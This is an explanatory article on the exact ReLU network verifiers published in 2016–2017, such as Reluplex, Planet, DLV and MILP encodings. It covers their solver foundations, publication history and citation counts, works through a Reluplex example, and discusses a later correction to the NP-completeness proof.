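# The exact neural network verifiers of 2017: Reluplex, Planet, DLV and the first mixed-integer formulations

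## What it means to verify a ReLU network, and how far this had got by 2016

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only a sample of the inputs. For example, the sensor readings that reach a network in a car or an aircraft vary continuously, so a test set of any size leaves almost all possible inputs untried. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

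Between October 2016 and December 2017, several research groups published programs meant to take a trained network and a property, and return either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it. Most of these programs exploited the fact that the nodes in ReLU networks, a very common kind, compute a function made of two straight lines.

### The network and its phases

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each node multiplies the values from the layer before by a set of weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Training chooses the weights and biases, and verification takes them as they are. If V₁ is the list of input values, each later layer i computes

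Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where Wᵢ holds the weights, Bᵢ holds the biases, and ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the function max(0, z). It passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The output layer often leaves the ReLU out. Image networks also contain convolutional layers, but Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, notes that for verification these are just weighted sums that share some of their weights.

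For a given input, each ReLU is in one of two phases, corresponding to the two linear pieces of its function. It is active if its sum is positive, and outputs that sum, or inactive if its sum is negative, and outputs zero. A sum of exactly zero, where the two pieces meet, counts as either phase.

The phases of the nodes account for all of the network's nonlinearity. Once every phase is known, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each phase also puts one linear inequality on the input, and the inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities form a convex region with flat sides. Together these regions cover the input space, with a different linear function on each.

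A toy network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y shows this. The first hidden node computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(-x), and the output is their sum. For x = 0.3 the hidden values are 0.3 and 0, and for x = -0.3 they are 0 and 0.3. The output is 0.3 both times, and in general the network computes the absolute value |x|. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the same network as its running example and states that the network's output always equals its input. That is true only for x ≥ 0, but the error doesn't affect the example, where x runs from 0 to 1.

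### The verification query

Verifying a network means determining whether any input in a given region makes the network's output violate a given property. In Ehlers's formulation, a verification query consists of the network and a set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The verifier must either find an input that, together with the network's output for it, satisfies the constraints, or conclude that there is none. A property that involves "or" can also be expressed this way by adding nodes at the end of the network that compute whether it holds.

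The constraints describe a violation of the desired behaviour, so SAT ("satisfiable") means that a violating input exists, and UNSAT means that none does and the property holds. For example, a collision-avoidance network should always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. To check this, the constraints require that the other aircraft is far away and that the network issues a different advisory.

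Much of the work discussed below concerns local robustness, the property that every input within a set distance of a given input receives the same label. Distance usually means the largest change to any single input value. One way to check local robustness for a classifier with ten labels is to run nine queries, one for each other label, to determine whether any input within that distance receives that label.

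Two queries on the toy network will serve as examples:

- **Query A:** is there an x in [0, 1] with y in [0.5, 1]?
- **Query B:** is there an x in [-0.25, 0.25] with y of at least 0.5?

Query A is SAT because the input x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5, which can be confirmed by running the network once. Query B is UNSAT because |x| cannot exceed 0.25 on that range. A proof of this has to cover every input, and the most direct way is to check each combination of phases.

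| ReLU(x) | ReLU(-x) | Inputs in this case | Output | Can y reach 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0 only | y = x - x = 0 | no |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.25 | y = x, at most 0.25 | no |
| inactive | active | -0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0 | y = -x, at most 0.25 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 only | y = 0 | no |

Two hidden nodes give four cases, and n hidden nodes give up to 2ⁿ. With 20 nodes that is about a million, which a computer can work through. The ACAS Xu networks are 45 small networks that approximate the advisory table of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Many of these cases will contain no inputs, or only a tiny region of them, like the two rows above that hold at a single point. The difficulty is identifying such cases without checking every case individually. Since the verification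 problem is NP-complete, nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

### Sound, complete and exact

A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a real counterexample. An exact verifier is both sound and complete for the class of networks and properties it accepts.

A verifier can easily be sound without being complete. On query B, for example, a verifier that tracks only the range of each node would find that ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x) each lie between 0 and 0.25, and that their sum therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. This is correct, but it does not exclude y = 0.5, because the ranges don't capture the fact that the two hidden nodes cannot both be at 0.25 for the same x. The verifier would have to answer "don't know", although it could prove the slightly weaker claim that y stays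 below 0.6. Random testing finds only real violations, but it can never prove that there are none.

A complete verifier may need longer than anyone is prepared to wait, and researchers compare such tools by how many queries they finish before a time limit. The definitions of "sound" and "complete" also vary slightly. Katz and colleagues call a verifier sound only if both its SAT and UNSAT answers are correct. Their definition of "complete" requires only that some sequence of steps leads to an answer, and they prove separately that a suitable strategy always stops.

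### The solvers underneath

The groups all built on general-purpose solvers that other fields had refined over decades. Their tools differ mainly in which solver each group chose and what the group added to it.

A linear program (LP) is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, with or without a linear quantity to optimise. An LP solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, or reports that none exist. The standard algorithm is the simplex method. The version relevant here keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs values that are out of bounds, until all of them fit or one provably cannot. Simplex can take exponential time in theory but, as Ehlers notes, it is often faster in practice than algorithms with better guarantees. Each row of the table above is a small LP. An LP cannot express a choice between cases, because its solutions always form a convex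 set and the two pieces of a ReLU together do not.

A SAT solver handles choices, using only true-or-false variables. SAT is short for satisfiability, which is also where the answers SAT and UNSAT come from. The solver takes a list of clauses such as "a or not b" and looks for an assignment that makes every clause true. It guesses a value for one variable and derives what follows. For example, if a clause reads "a or b" and a is false, then b must be true. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver traces the contradiction back to the guesses responsible, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. The phase of a ReLU translates naturally into a true-or-false variable, but the network's weights do not.

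A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver with a solver for a theory such as linear arithmetic. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, give a small example with three constraints: x ≥ y, either y > 0 or x > 0, and y ≤ 0. The SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable. Since y > 0 must be false, it proposes that x > 0 is true. The arithmetic solver then confirms that x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 can hold together. If they could not, it would return the reason as a new clause, and the SAT solver would continue searching. A ReLU is encoded as a choice between two phases: either its input is negative and its output is zero, or its input is at least zero and its output equals its input. This encoding is simple and exact, but Katz and colleagues found it practical only for very small networks, because the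 solver ends up enumerating the combinations of phases.

The last of these tools comes from operations research. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must take whole-number values, here 0 or 1, so each of these variables can represent the phase of one ReLU. MILP solvers generally work by branch and bound. They first drop the whole-number requirement and solve the resulting LP. If a variable that should be 0 or 1 comes out as 0.5, the solver splits the problem in two, sets the variable to 0 in one half and to 1 in the other, and solves the LP for each. It abandons a branch when the LP there has no solution, or none that could beat the best whole-number solution found so far. Solvers also add inequalities, known as cutting planes, that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones.

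### What these methods could handle before 2017

The networks researchers could verify with such solvers were very small. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, worked with a network of six inputs, three hidden nodes and one output. (Ehlers later gave the size as 6 nodes.) It predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The property to verify was that the prediction stayed within set limits. The hidden nodes used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, so there were no linear pieces to enumerate. Their tool NeVer enclosed the curve in a staircase of boxes and passed the resulting constraints to the solver HySAT. If HySAT reported a violation that the real network did not reproduce, NeVer made the boxes narrower and tried again.

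The intended limit was 0.35 metres either side of the centre. NeVer found real violations of that limit, and the tightest limit it proved was 0.575 metres, which took about six seconds. On a network with three hidden nodes, HySAT checked a looser limit in 0.13 seconds with the coarsest boxes, but took about 27 hours when the boxes were made a hundred times narrower for more precision.

Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then compared SMT solvers extensively on networks of the same type, a task they called an outstanding challenge for such solvers. According to Katz and colleagues, the largest networks Pulina and Tacchella could handle had 20 hidden nodes. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) tried to verify a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Ehlers reports that this problem was already challenging with 26 nodes, even with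 a state-of-the-art SMT solver that they had extended for the purpose. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Scheibler and colleagues also had to reason about the non-linear physics of the pole, but Leofante and colleagues judge the limits to be essentially the same. As late as November 2016, the blog post *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016) described the network from the 2010 case study as "tiny" and the technique's ability to scale to realistic sizes as unclear.

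By then, research on adversarial examples had shown that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a correctly labelled input can make an otherwise accurate network mislabel it. A search method can fail to find such a change even when one exists, so anyone who wanted to rely on a network needed stronger evidence than a failed search.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, came closest to applying solvers to networks of practical size, but they gave up exactness to do so. They measured a network's robustness at a given image by the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They first formulated this exactly, with each ReLU as a choice between two cases, and noted that the resulting problem is usually intractable. They then ran the network on the image, recorded which case each ReLU fell into, and kept only that case. This leaves a single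 LP, whose solution is the nearest input that receives the network's second-choice label while every ReLU stays in its recorded case.

The LP took about 1.5 seconds per image on LeNet, a network that reads handwritten digits, and 10 to 15 seconds on a 23-layer network that classifies small colour photographs. It also exposed a flaw in how researchers had been measuring robustness. When each pixel could change by at most 20 on the 0-255 scale, the LP found adversarial examples for 7.15% of LeNet's test images, while an established search method found them for only 1.32%. Bastani and colleagues then retrained LeNet on the examples from the established method. The rate measured by that method fell to 0.99%, but the rate measured by the LP fell only to 6.97%, because the network had mostly learned to withstand the search method that produced its training examples.

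The LP's own count is open to the same objection, though to a lesser degree, because the LP searches only one of the network's many linear regions. The distance it reports can be too large but never too small, and its failure to find a violation doesn't rule one out elsewhere. In the toy network, suppose x can be anywhere in [-1, 0.3], the given input is 0.1, and a violation means y is at least 0.5. At 0.1 the first hidden node is active and the second inactive, so the LP searches only x between 0 and 0.3 and finds no violation, although x = -0.5 is one. Katz and colleagues also noted that it is unclear what the method should do when a node is exactly on the boundary between its phases, as both hidden nodes are at x = 0.

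## Who published what, where and when, from October 2016 to December 2017

Almost all of this work appeared first on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues at the University of Oxford posted the earliest preprint, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, on 21 October 2016. It presented DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool that searches a discretised neighbourhood of an image for inputs that the network labels differently. On 3 February 2017, Katz and colleagues at Stanford University posted their paper on Reluplex, which extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs.

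Two German preprints followed in the spring. On 28 April, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) of fortiss, a research institute attached to the Technical University of Munich, posted *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, which translates the network into a MILP to compute how much disturbance a classifier tolerates. On 3 May, Ehlers, of the University of Bremen and the research centre DFKI, posted the paper on his tool Planet, which combines a SAT solver with a linear relaxation of the network.

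Most of the later preprints used MILP. In June, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) published *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, on whether a network can produce a given output. In September, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) introduced Sherlock in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*. Sherlock alternates a local search with MILP queries to find the largest and smallest possible output. In November, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues recast Reluplex and Planet as forms of branch and bound in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) worked on a tighter and faster MILP encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. In December, Fischetti and Jo (2017) approached the same encoding from optimisation research in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer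 Linear Programs*.

| First preprint | Authors | Institutions | Tool | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2016 | Huang and colleagues | Oxford | DLV | CAV, July 2017 |
| 3 February 2017 | Katz and colleagues | Stanford | Reluplex | CAV, July 2017 |
| 28 April 2017 | Cheng and colleagues | fortiss, Munich | no name | ATVA, October 2017 |
| 3 May 2017 | Ehlers | Bremen and DFKI | Planet | ATVA, October 2017 |
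| June 2017 | Lomuscio and Maganti | Imperial College London | no name | none by late 2018 |
| September 2017 | Dutta and colleagues | Colorado and SRI | Sherlock | NASA Formal Methods Symposium, 2018 |
| November 2017 | Bunel and colleagues | Oxford, DeepMind and the Alan Turing Institute | branch-and-bound variants | NeurIPS, 2018 |
| November 2017 | Tjeng and colleagues | MIT | MIPVerify | ICLR, 2019 |
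| December 2017 | Fischetti and Jo | Padua and Montreal | no name | *Constraints*, 2018 |

These are the dates of the first versions, and several of the papers changed substantially afterwards. For example, Bunel and colleagues credit the encoding in the last MIT paper to "Tjeng & Tedrake", without Xiao. A year later, *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) cites all three authors, but under the title "Verifying neural networks with mixed integer programming". The version that most people now read therefore has a different title from the November 2017 version, and probably an additional author. The table also omits some work, such as a 2017 paper by Carlini and others that Tjeng and colleagues list among the complete verifiers that use SMT solvers.

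The groups had different reasons for taking up the problem. The Stanford team included SMT solver developers and two researchers, Julian and Kochenderfer, who had already co-written a paper on compressing the collision-avoidance tables behind the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues thank a member of the US Federal Aviation Administration for comments, and Intel paid for part of the work. Cheng and colleagues had self-driving cars in mind and wanted to calculate how much sensor error a network can tolerate, so that engineers could design the sensors separately from the network. Lomuscio and Maganti had worked on verifying multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, and expected machine learning to supply many of the components soon.

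### How independent the groups were

The papers' related-work sections are the best evidence of how much each group knew about the others. Most of the surviving texts are revisions, however, and a citation in a revised paper shows only that the group knew of the other work by the time of the revision. The group may have designed its own method before learning of it.

Huang and colleagues had no direct competitor to cite in October 2016. Their revised text compares DLV with the earlier work of Pulina and Tacchella, Scheibler and colleagues, and Bastani and colleagues, and with Reluplex, which they note appeared after their first version. The Oxford group was also in touch with both research communities interested in the question. They thank three researchers for discussions: Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who worked on adversarial examples, and Martin Fränzle, who co-authored a paper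 on iSAT3, the SMT solver that Scheibler and colleagues had extended for their pole-balancing network.

Katz and colleagues cite the DLV preprint and the paper by Bastani and colleagues as evidence that general-purpose solvers perform poorly on neural networks, which is the problem they designed Reluplex to overcome. They also criticise DLV for checking only a finite set of points.

From then on, newcomers tended to define their contribution by what Reluplex or DLV could not do. Cheng and colleagues, who cite both preprints, present their encoding as an extension of Reluplex's to more kinds of node, including max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image networks. They contrast their measure of resilience, which covers all inputs to a network, with DLV's analysis of one image at a time.

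The paper Ehlers published on Planet was partly a response to Reluplex, although he may have done some of the work before February 2017. He compared Planet with the SMT solver Yices and the MILP solver Gurobi, explaining that these two had performed best in the tests by Katz and colleagues at Stanford. He also gave Reluplex's lack of support for max-pooling nodes as a reason for building a new tool.

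The evidence of independence is stronger for the two German papers. Their preprints appeared in the same week, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ehlers cited the other, even in their revised texts. Both papers nevertheless handle max-pooling nodes, and both begin by passing the range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, to find limits on the value of every node. Common background probably explains these similarities better than contact between Munich and Bremen, since both groups had read the same few papers and the limits are easy to compute.

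Only Lomuscio and Maganti address the matter outright. They describe Reluplex as "conducted independently from this research" and add that it had been online for some time before they submitted their own paper. They also acknowledge that the Stanford group had already proposed informal linear encodings for single neurons. Their list of earlier verification work does not include Planet, the work of Pulina and Tacchella, or the paper by Cheng and colleagues, whose MILP encoding closely resembles theirs and had been public since April.

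Similarly, the related-work section of the September preprint by Dutta and colleagues covers Reluplex, DLV, and the papers by Bastani and by Pulina and Tacchella, but no earlier verifier based on MILP. Several groups appear to have arrived at much the same encoding independently within a few months. It was an obvious thing to try for anyone with a MILP solver, because it is based on the big-M method, a way to write an either-or condition as linear inequalities with a 0-1 variable and a large constant. Cheng and colleagues call this method "well-known" and cite a 2002 review of it.

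By contrast, the two November papers refer to each other, at least in their revised versions. Bunel and colleagues take their MILP encoding from the MIT preprint, and Tjeng and colleagues recommend the Oxford paper as an overview of the field. Most of the methods can fairly be called independent in origin, but nearly everyone who published after February 2017 knew of Reluplex and DLV and took them into account when writing.

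### What the groups thought of each other's tools

The November 2016 blog post *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* responded to the DLV preprint almost immediately. Most of the other reactions from these months are in the papers themselves, and the most common complaint was that a competing tool handled networks that were too small or questions that were too narrow.

Huang and colleagues were the first to criticize Reluplex. They accepted that it could check more general properties than DLV, but noted that it had been demonstrated on networks with 300 ReLUs, whereas their own network for handwritten digits had 630,016. Since Reluplex encodes the whole network at once, they thought it unclear whether it could ever handle a network that large. The comparison somewhat overstates DLV's advantage, because in the experiments on handwritten digits DLV varied at most 450 of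 the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. Cheng and colleagues thought SMT solvers in general might also be able to compute maximum perturbation bounds, but were similarly unsure how well this would work on complex networks.

Ehlers made the second complaint, that DLV tests only whether a label stays the same. He considered it important to verify other properties too. Planet solves linear programs for every node before its main search starts, and on a standard digit-reading network a single one took more than 30 minutes, so he had to simplify the network before Planet could handle it. He conceded that DLV does not have this problem. Lomuscio and Maganti made the same complaint about DLV, but granted that it accepts any activation function, while their own method accepts only ReLUs.

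Lomuscio and Maganti believed that their way of using a MILP solver was much more efficient than the one Katz and colleagues had tested, but wrote in June that they could not compare the two in depth until Stanford released all its data. By September the Reluplex solver was available and Dutta and colleagues ran Sherlock against it, but they reported that the Stanford test scenarios were still not public. Without shared test problems, each group measured its tool on networks it had trained itself: a pole-balancing controller at Imperial College, simulated highway traffic and a simple game at fortiss, and colliding vehicles in Bremen. As of autumn 2017, the published figures did not show which tool was fastest.

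Bunel and colleagues collected test cases from the earlier papers, added new ones, and ran what they describe as the first experimental comparison of the methods. They left out DLV, which came from their own university, because they did not think it gave a formal guarantee.

### Conferences and journals

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and hardware, took up the first four papers quickly. The proceedings of the 29th conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), held in Heidelberg from 24 to 28 July 2017, contain both the DLV and Reluplex papers. The DLV paper, by Huang and colleagues, comes first, on pages 3 to 29 of the first volume, and they call it an "invited paper". Conference organisers invite such papers themselves, so its position reflects their interest in the subject more than a verdict by ordinary reviewers. The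 Reluplex paper, by Katz and colleagues, is on pages 97 to 117 of the same volume. It carries the conference's artifact-evaluation badge, which means that a committee examined the software as well as the text, but not that every answer the software gives is correct.

CAV had already published Pulina and Tacchella's case study on the topic in 2010. Two papers in one volume, one of them invited, marked a clear increase in attention.

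The other two papers followed in October at the 15th symposium on Automated Technology for Verification and Analysis (ATVA) in Pune, India. Cheng and colleagues' paper is on pages 251 to 268 of the proceedings, and Ehlers's is on pages 269 to 286. All four papers went from preprint to proceedings in nine months or less.

The later preprints took longer to be published and mostly appeared elsewhere. Both November papers went to machine-learning conferences. Bunel and colleagues published theirs at NeurIPS in 2018, and Tjeng and colleagues published theirs at ICLR in 2019, about a year and a half after the first version of their preprint. Fischetti and Jo published in *Constraints*, a journal on constraint solving and optimisation. They changed the title to "Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization", according to the reference list of *When to Trust AI* (2023). In the acknowledgements,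 they thank Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Andrea Lodi, a specialist in integer programming. At the end of 2018, other researchers in the field were still citing Lomuscio and Maganti's paper as a preprint.

This spread of venues soon gave the subject three audiences, in formal methods, machine learning and optimisation. It may also help explain why some authors missed each other's work.

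### Citation counts

Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly publications and counts the citations between them, gave these figures in spring 2026:

| Paper | Published | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues | July 2017 | 904 |
| DLV, by Huang and colleagues | July 2017 | 507 |
| MILP encoding, by Cheng and colleagues | October 2017 | 127 |

Age cannot explain these differences, although older papers usually have more citations. Reluplex has almost 1.8 times as many citations as DLV, which came out in the same volume and had been online for longer. The third paper appeared less than three months after those two and has about a seventh as many citations as Reluplex. The counts are good evidence that later authors referred to Reluplex most often of the three.

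Crossref's citation counts are less reliable as totals. Crossref depends on the reference lists that publishers send it, and a reference to a preprint may not count towards the conference version. Such references are common in this field. Cheng and colleagues, for example, cite both Reluplex and DLV as preprints. A comparison of totals would be meaningless for a paper like Lomuscio and Maganti's, which had no published version to attach the citations to.

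A citation also does not show whether the citing author agreed with the paper or used its method. Katz and colleagues cite DLV partly to criticise it, and Bunel and colleagues cite it to explain why they excluded it. A tool can also be cited for years as the standard that newer tools outperform. Tjeng and colleagues, for example, cite Reluplex as the state of the art among SMT-based tools and report that their own verifier is two to three orders of magnitude faster.

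The DLV, Reluplex and Planet teams all put their code online. Tjeng and colleagues wanted to compare their verifier with the four earlier ones based on MILP, including the one from fortiss, but found no public code for them, so they had to estimate the difference by switching off parts of their own program.

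## Reluplex: building the ReLU into the simplex method

General-purpose SMT solvers end up trying the combinations of phases one by one, and Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex (short for "ReLU with Simplex") to avoid this. An LP solver is fast as long as it has no cases to choose between, so they gave it the ReLUs as a new kind of constraint and split a node into its two phases only when other steps had failed. They expected that most nodes would never need a split, because the other constraints would settle their phases or because the answer wouldn't depend on which phase they were in.

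### The simplex method

A simplex solver keeps a trial value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, along with a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation has a single variable on the left, called a basic variable, and expresses it in terms of the non-basic variables on the right. The solver can change the value of a non-basic variable directly, then uses the equations to recalculate the basic variables.

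A constraint such as x + 2z ≥ 4 enters the tableau as the equation s = x + 2z, where s is a new basic variable with a lower bound of 4. All values start at zero. The equations therefore hold from the beginning, but some variables may be out of bounds, as s is here. The solver repairs them with two operations:

- **Update** changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
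- **Pivot** swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by rearranging an equation. For example, s = x + 2z becomes x = s - 2z, and the solver substitutes s - 2z for x in all the other equations. No values change.

If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the solver only has to update it. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver first makes it non-basic by pivoting it with a variable that has slack, meaning room to move in the needed direction without leaving its own bounds. The repair may push another variable out of bounds, which the solver then tries to repair.

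The search ends with a solution when every variable is within its bounds, or with proof that none exists when a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation has slack. For example, if x and z both have an upper bound of 1, s can never exceed 3, so the constraints have no solution. With suitable rules for choosing which variables to swap, simplex always reaches one of these two outcomes.

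### Letting a node's input and output disagree

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables. The backward-facing variable, b, holds the weighted sum from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable, f, holds the node's output. The tableau contains the equations between layers, but no equation between b and f. The solver keeps a separate list of these pairs and lets them temporarily violate f = max(0, b), much as simplex lets variables temporarily go out of bounds.

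The solver first runs simplex on the linear constraints alone. If they have no solution, the query is UNSAT, because the ReLUs could only rule out more values. If simplex finds a solution, the solver checks whether each pair satisfies f = max(0, b). If they all do, the query is SAT and the values of the input variables are the counterexample. Otherwise, the solver picks a pair that doesn't and either sets b to the value of f or sets f to max(0, b). It can change only a non-basic variable, so it may have to pivot first. The change often pushes some other variable out of bounds, and simplex runs again.

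Repairs can undo one another indefinitely, so the solver counts the repairs and pivots for each pair and splits the node when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. One branch assumes that the node is active and the other that it is inactive. If every node needed a split, the solver would have to check all 2ⁿ combinations.

The published rule for splitting is incomplete. It requires b to be at least 0 in the active branch and at most 0 in the inactive one, but places no new condition on f, so b = 1 and f = 3 would still be within bounds in the active branch. The proof that Reluplex can always reach an answer depends on such values being impossible once every node has been split. The pseudocode in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) fixes this by adding the equation f = b to the active branch and f = 0 to the inactive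 one.

What distinguishes Reluplex from plain branch and bound is that it tries to repair a node several times before branching on it.

### Query A, step by step

Query A asks whether the toy network can produce an output y between 0.5 and 1 from an input x between 0 and 1. Let b₁ and f₁ be the two variables of the first hidden node, and b₂ and f₂ those of the second. The network then gives three equations:

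a₁ = b₁ - x

a₂ = b₂ + x

a₃ = y - f₁ - f₂

The variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ start as basic variables, and each has both bounds set to 0 so that the equations describe the network. The forward-facing variables must be at least 0, and the backward-facing ones have no bounds. Katz and colleagues solve the query as follows.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
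| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with f₁, update a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b₁ and f₁ disagree |
| 3. Update b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, update a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with b₂, update a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

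After step 2, all the linear constraints hold, but the first hidden node violates its ReLU constraint because its input is 0 and its output is 0.5. Step 3 fixes this by raising the input, and steps 4 and 5 update x and the second node accordingly. The second node ends with an input of -0.5 and an output of 0, which satisfies its ReLU constraint. The solver reports SAT with x = 0.5, without splitting either node.

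### Bound tightening and back-jumping

The run above depended partly on a lucky choice. In step 2 the solver could equally have pivoted a₃ with f₂, which would have given the second node an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Raising b₂ to 0.5 repairs that pair but also sets a₂ to 0.5. Since x is already at its lower bound, the solver can bring a₂ back to 0 only by lowering b₂ again, which breaks the pair again.

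Bound tightening resolves this without a split. After the last pivot, the tableau contains the equation b₂ = a₂ - x. Since a₂ must be 0 and x is at least 0, b₂ cannot be positive. The second node is therefore inactive, f₂ is 0, and the output must come from the first node.

The solver can calculate an upper bound for a basic variable from its equation by taking the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. Reversing these choices gives a lower bound. If b is always positive or always negative within the new bounds, the node's phase is fixed. The solver can also use the new bounds to derive others.

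Query B, where x lies between -0.25 and 0.25 and y must be at least 0.5, does need a split. If the first node is active, x is at least 0, so the second node must be inactive and y equals x, which is at most 0.25. If the first node is inactive, the roles are reversed and y is again at most 0.25. Both branches contradict the requirement that y be at least 0.5, so the query is UNSAT after one split, whereas the direct method had to check four combinations of phases.

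On the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues likewise often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled all the others. Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time, but here it avoided enough splits to be worth the time. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through the whole tableau every few thousand pivots.

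New bounds can also put a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, a contradiction that means the current branch has no solution. If the solver tracks which splits led to the contradiction, it can often abandon more than the latest one. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their other branches. This is known as back-jumping, and SAT solvers had long used it.

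### Rounding

SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, which is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex can need millions of pivots on a large network, and the numerators and denominators may become very long. Katz and colleagues therefore used floating-point numbers and accepted some rounding error.

To limit the error, their program recalculated the initially basic variables from the original equations after every 5,000 pivots and added up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilt the tableau from the original equations. Rebuilding usually takes far fewer pivots than the search had made, so less error accumulates. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. The authors state that this procedure increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness, so the exactness they proved for the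 algorithm does not fully carry over to the program.

The paper also describes a shortcut that gives up exactness. If a node's input can fall only slightly below zero, the solver can ignore the negative part of its range and treat the node as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query, but failing to find one no longer proves that none exists.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

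Katz and colleagues also set out to prove that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which would mean that no algorithm for this problem is likely to be fast on every network. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer (here, SAT) has evidence that can be checked quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

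The proof that the problem is hard translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and consists of simple parts:

- "Not x" becomes 1 - x.
- A clause with the statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 - max(0, 1 - q₁ - q₂ - q₃). This is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is.
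- The output node adds up the values of the n clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can be n.

If all inputs are 0 or 1, the query is SAT exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The input constraints of a verification query can only restrict each input to a range, however, so the network needs an additional part that rules out values between 0 and 1. For this the authors used the expression

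max(0, ε - x) + max(0, x - 1 + ε)

with a very small ε, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 meet this condition.

Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this is wrong. For x = 2ε the expression is 0, which the condition allows, and every x from 0 to 1 satisfies the condition. If every input is 0.5, then every statement and its negation have the value 0.5, the three statements in each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause outputs 1. The query is therefore always SAT, even if no assignment satisfies the formula.

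Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty part with

max(0, ½ - x) + max(0, x - ½) - ½

and required the result to be exactly 0. Below ½ this expression equals -x, and from ½ upwards it equals x - 1, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The inputs are then true or false as intended, and the rest of the original construction works. Katz and colleagues corrected the same error slightly differently in an extended version of their paper.

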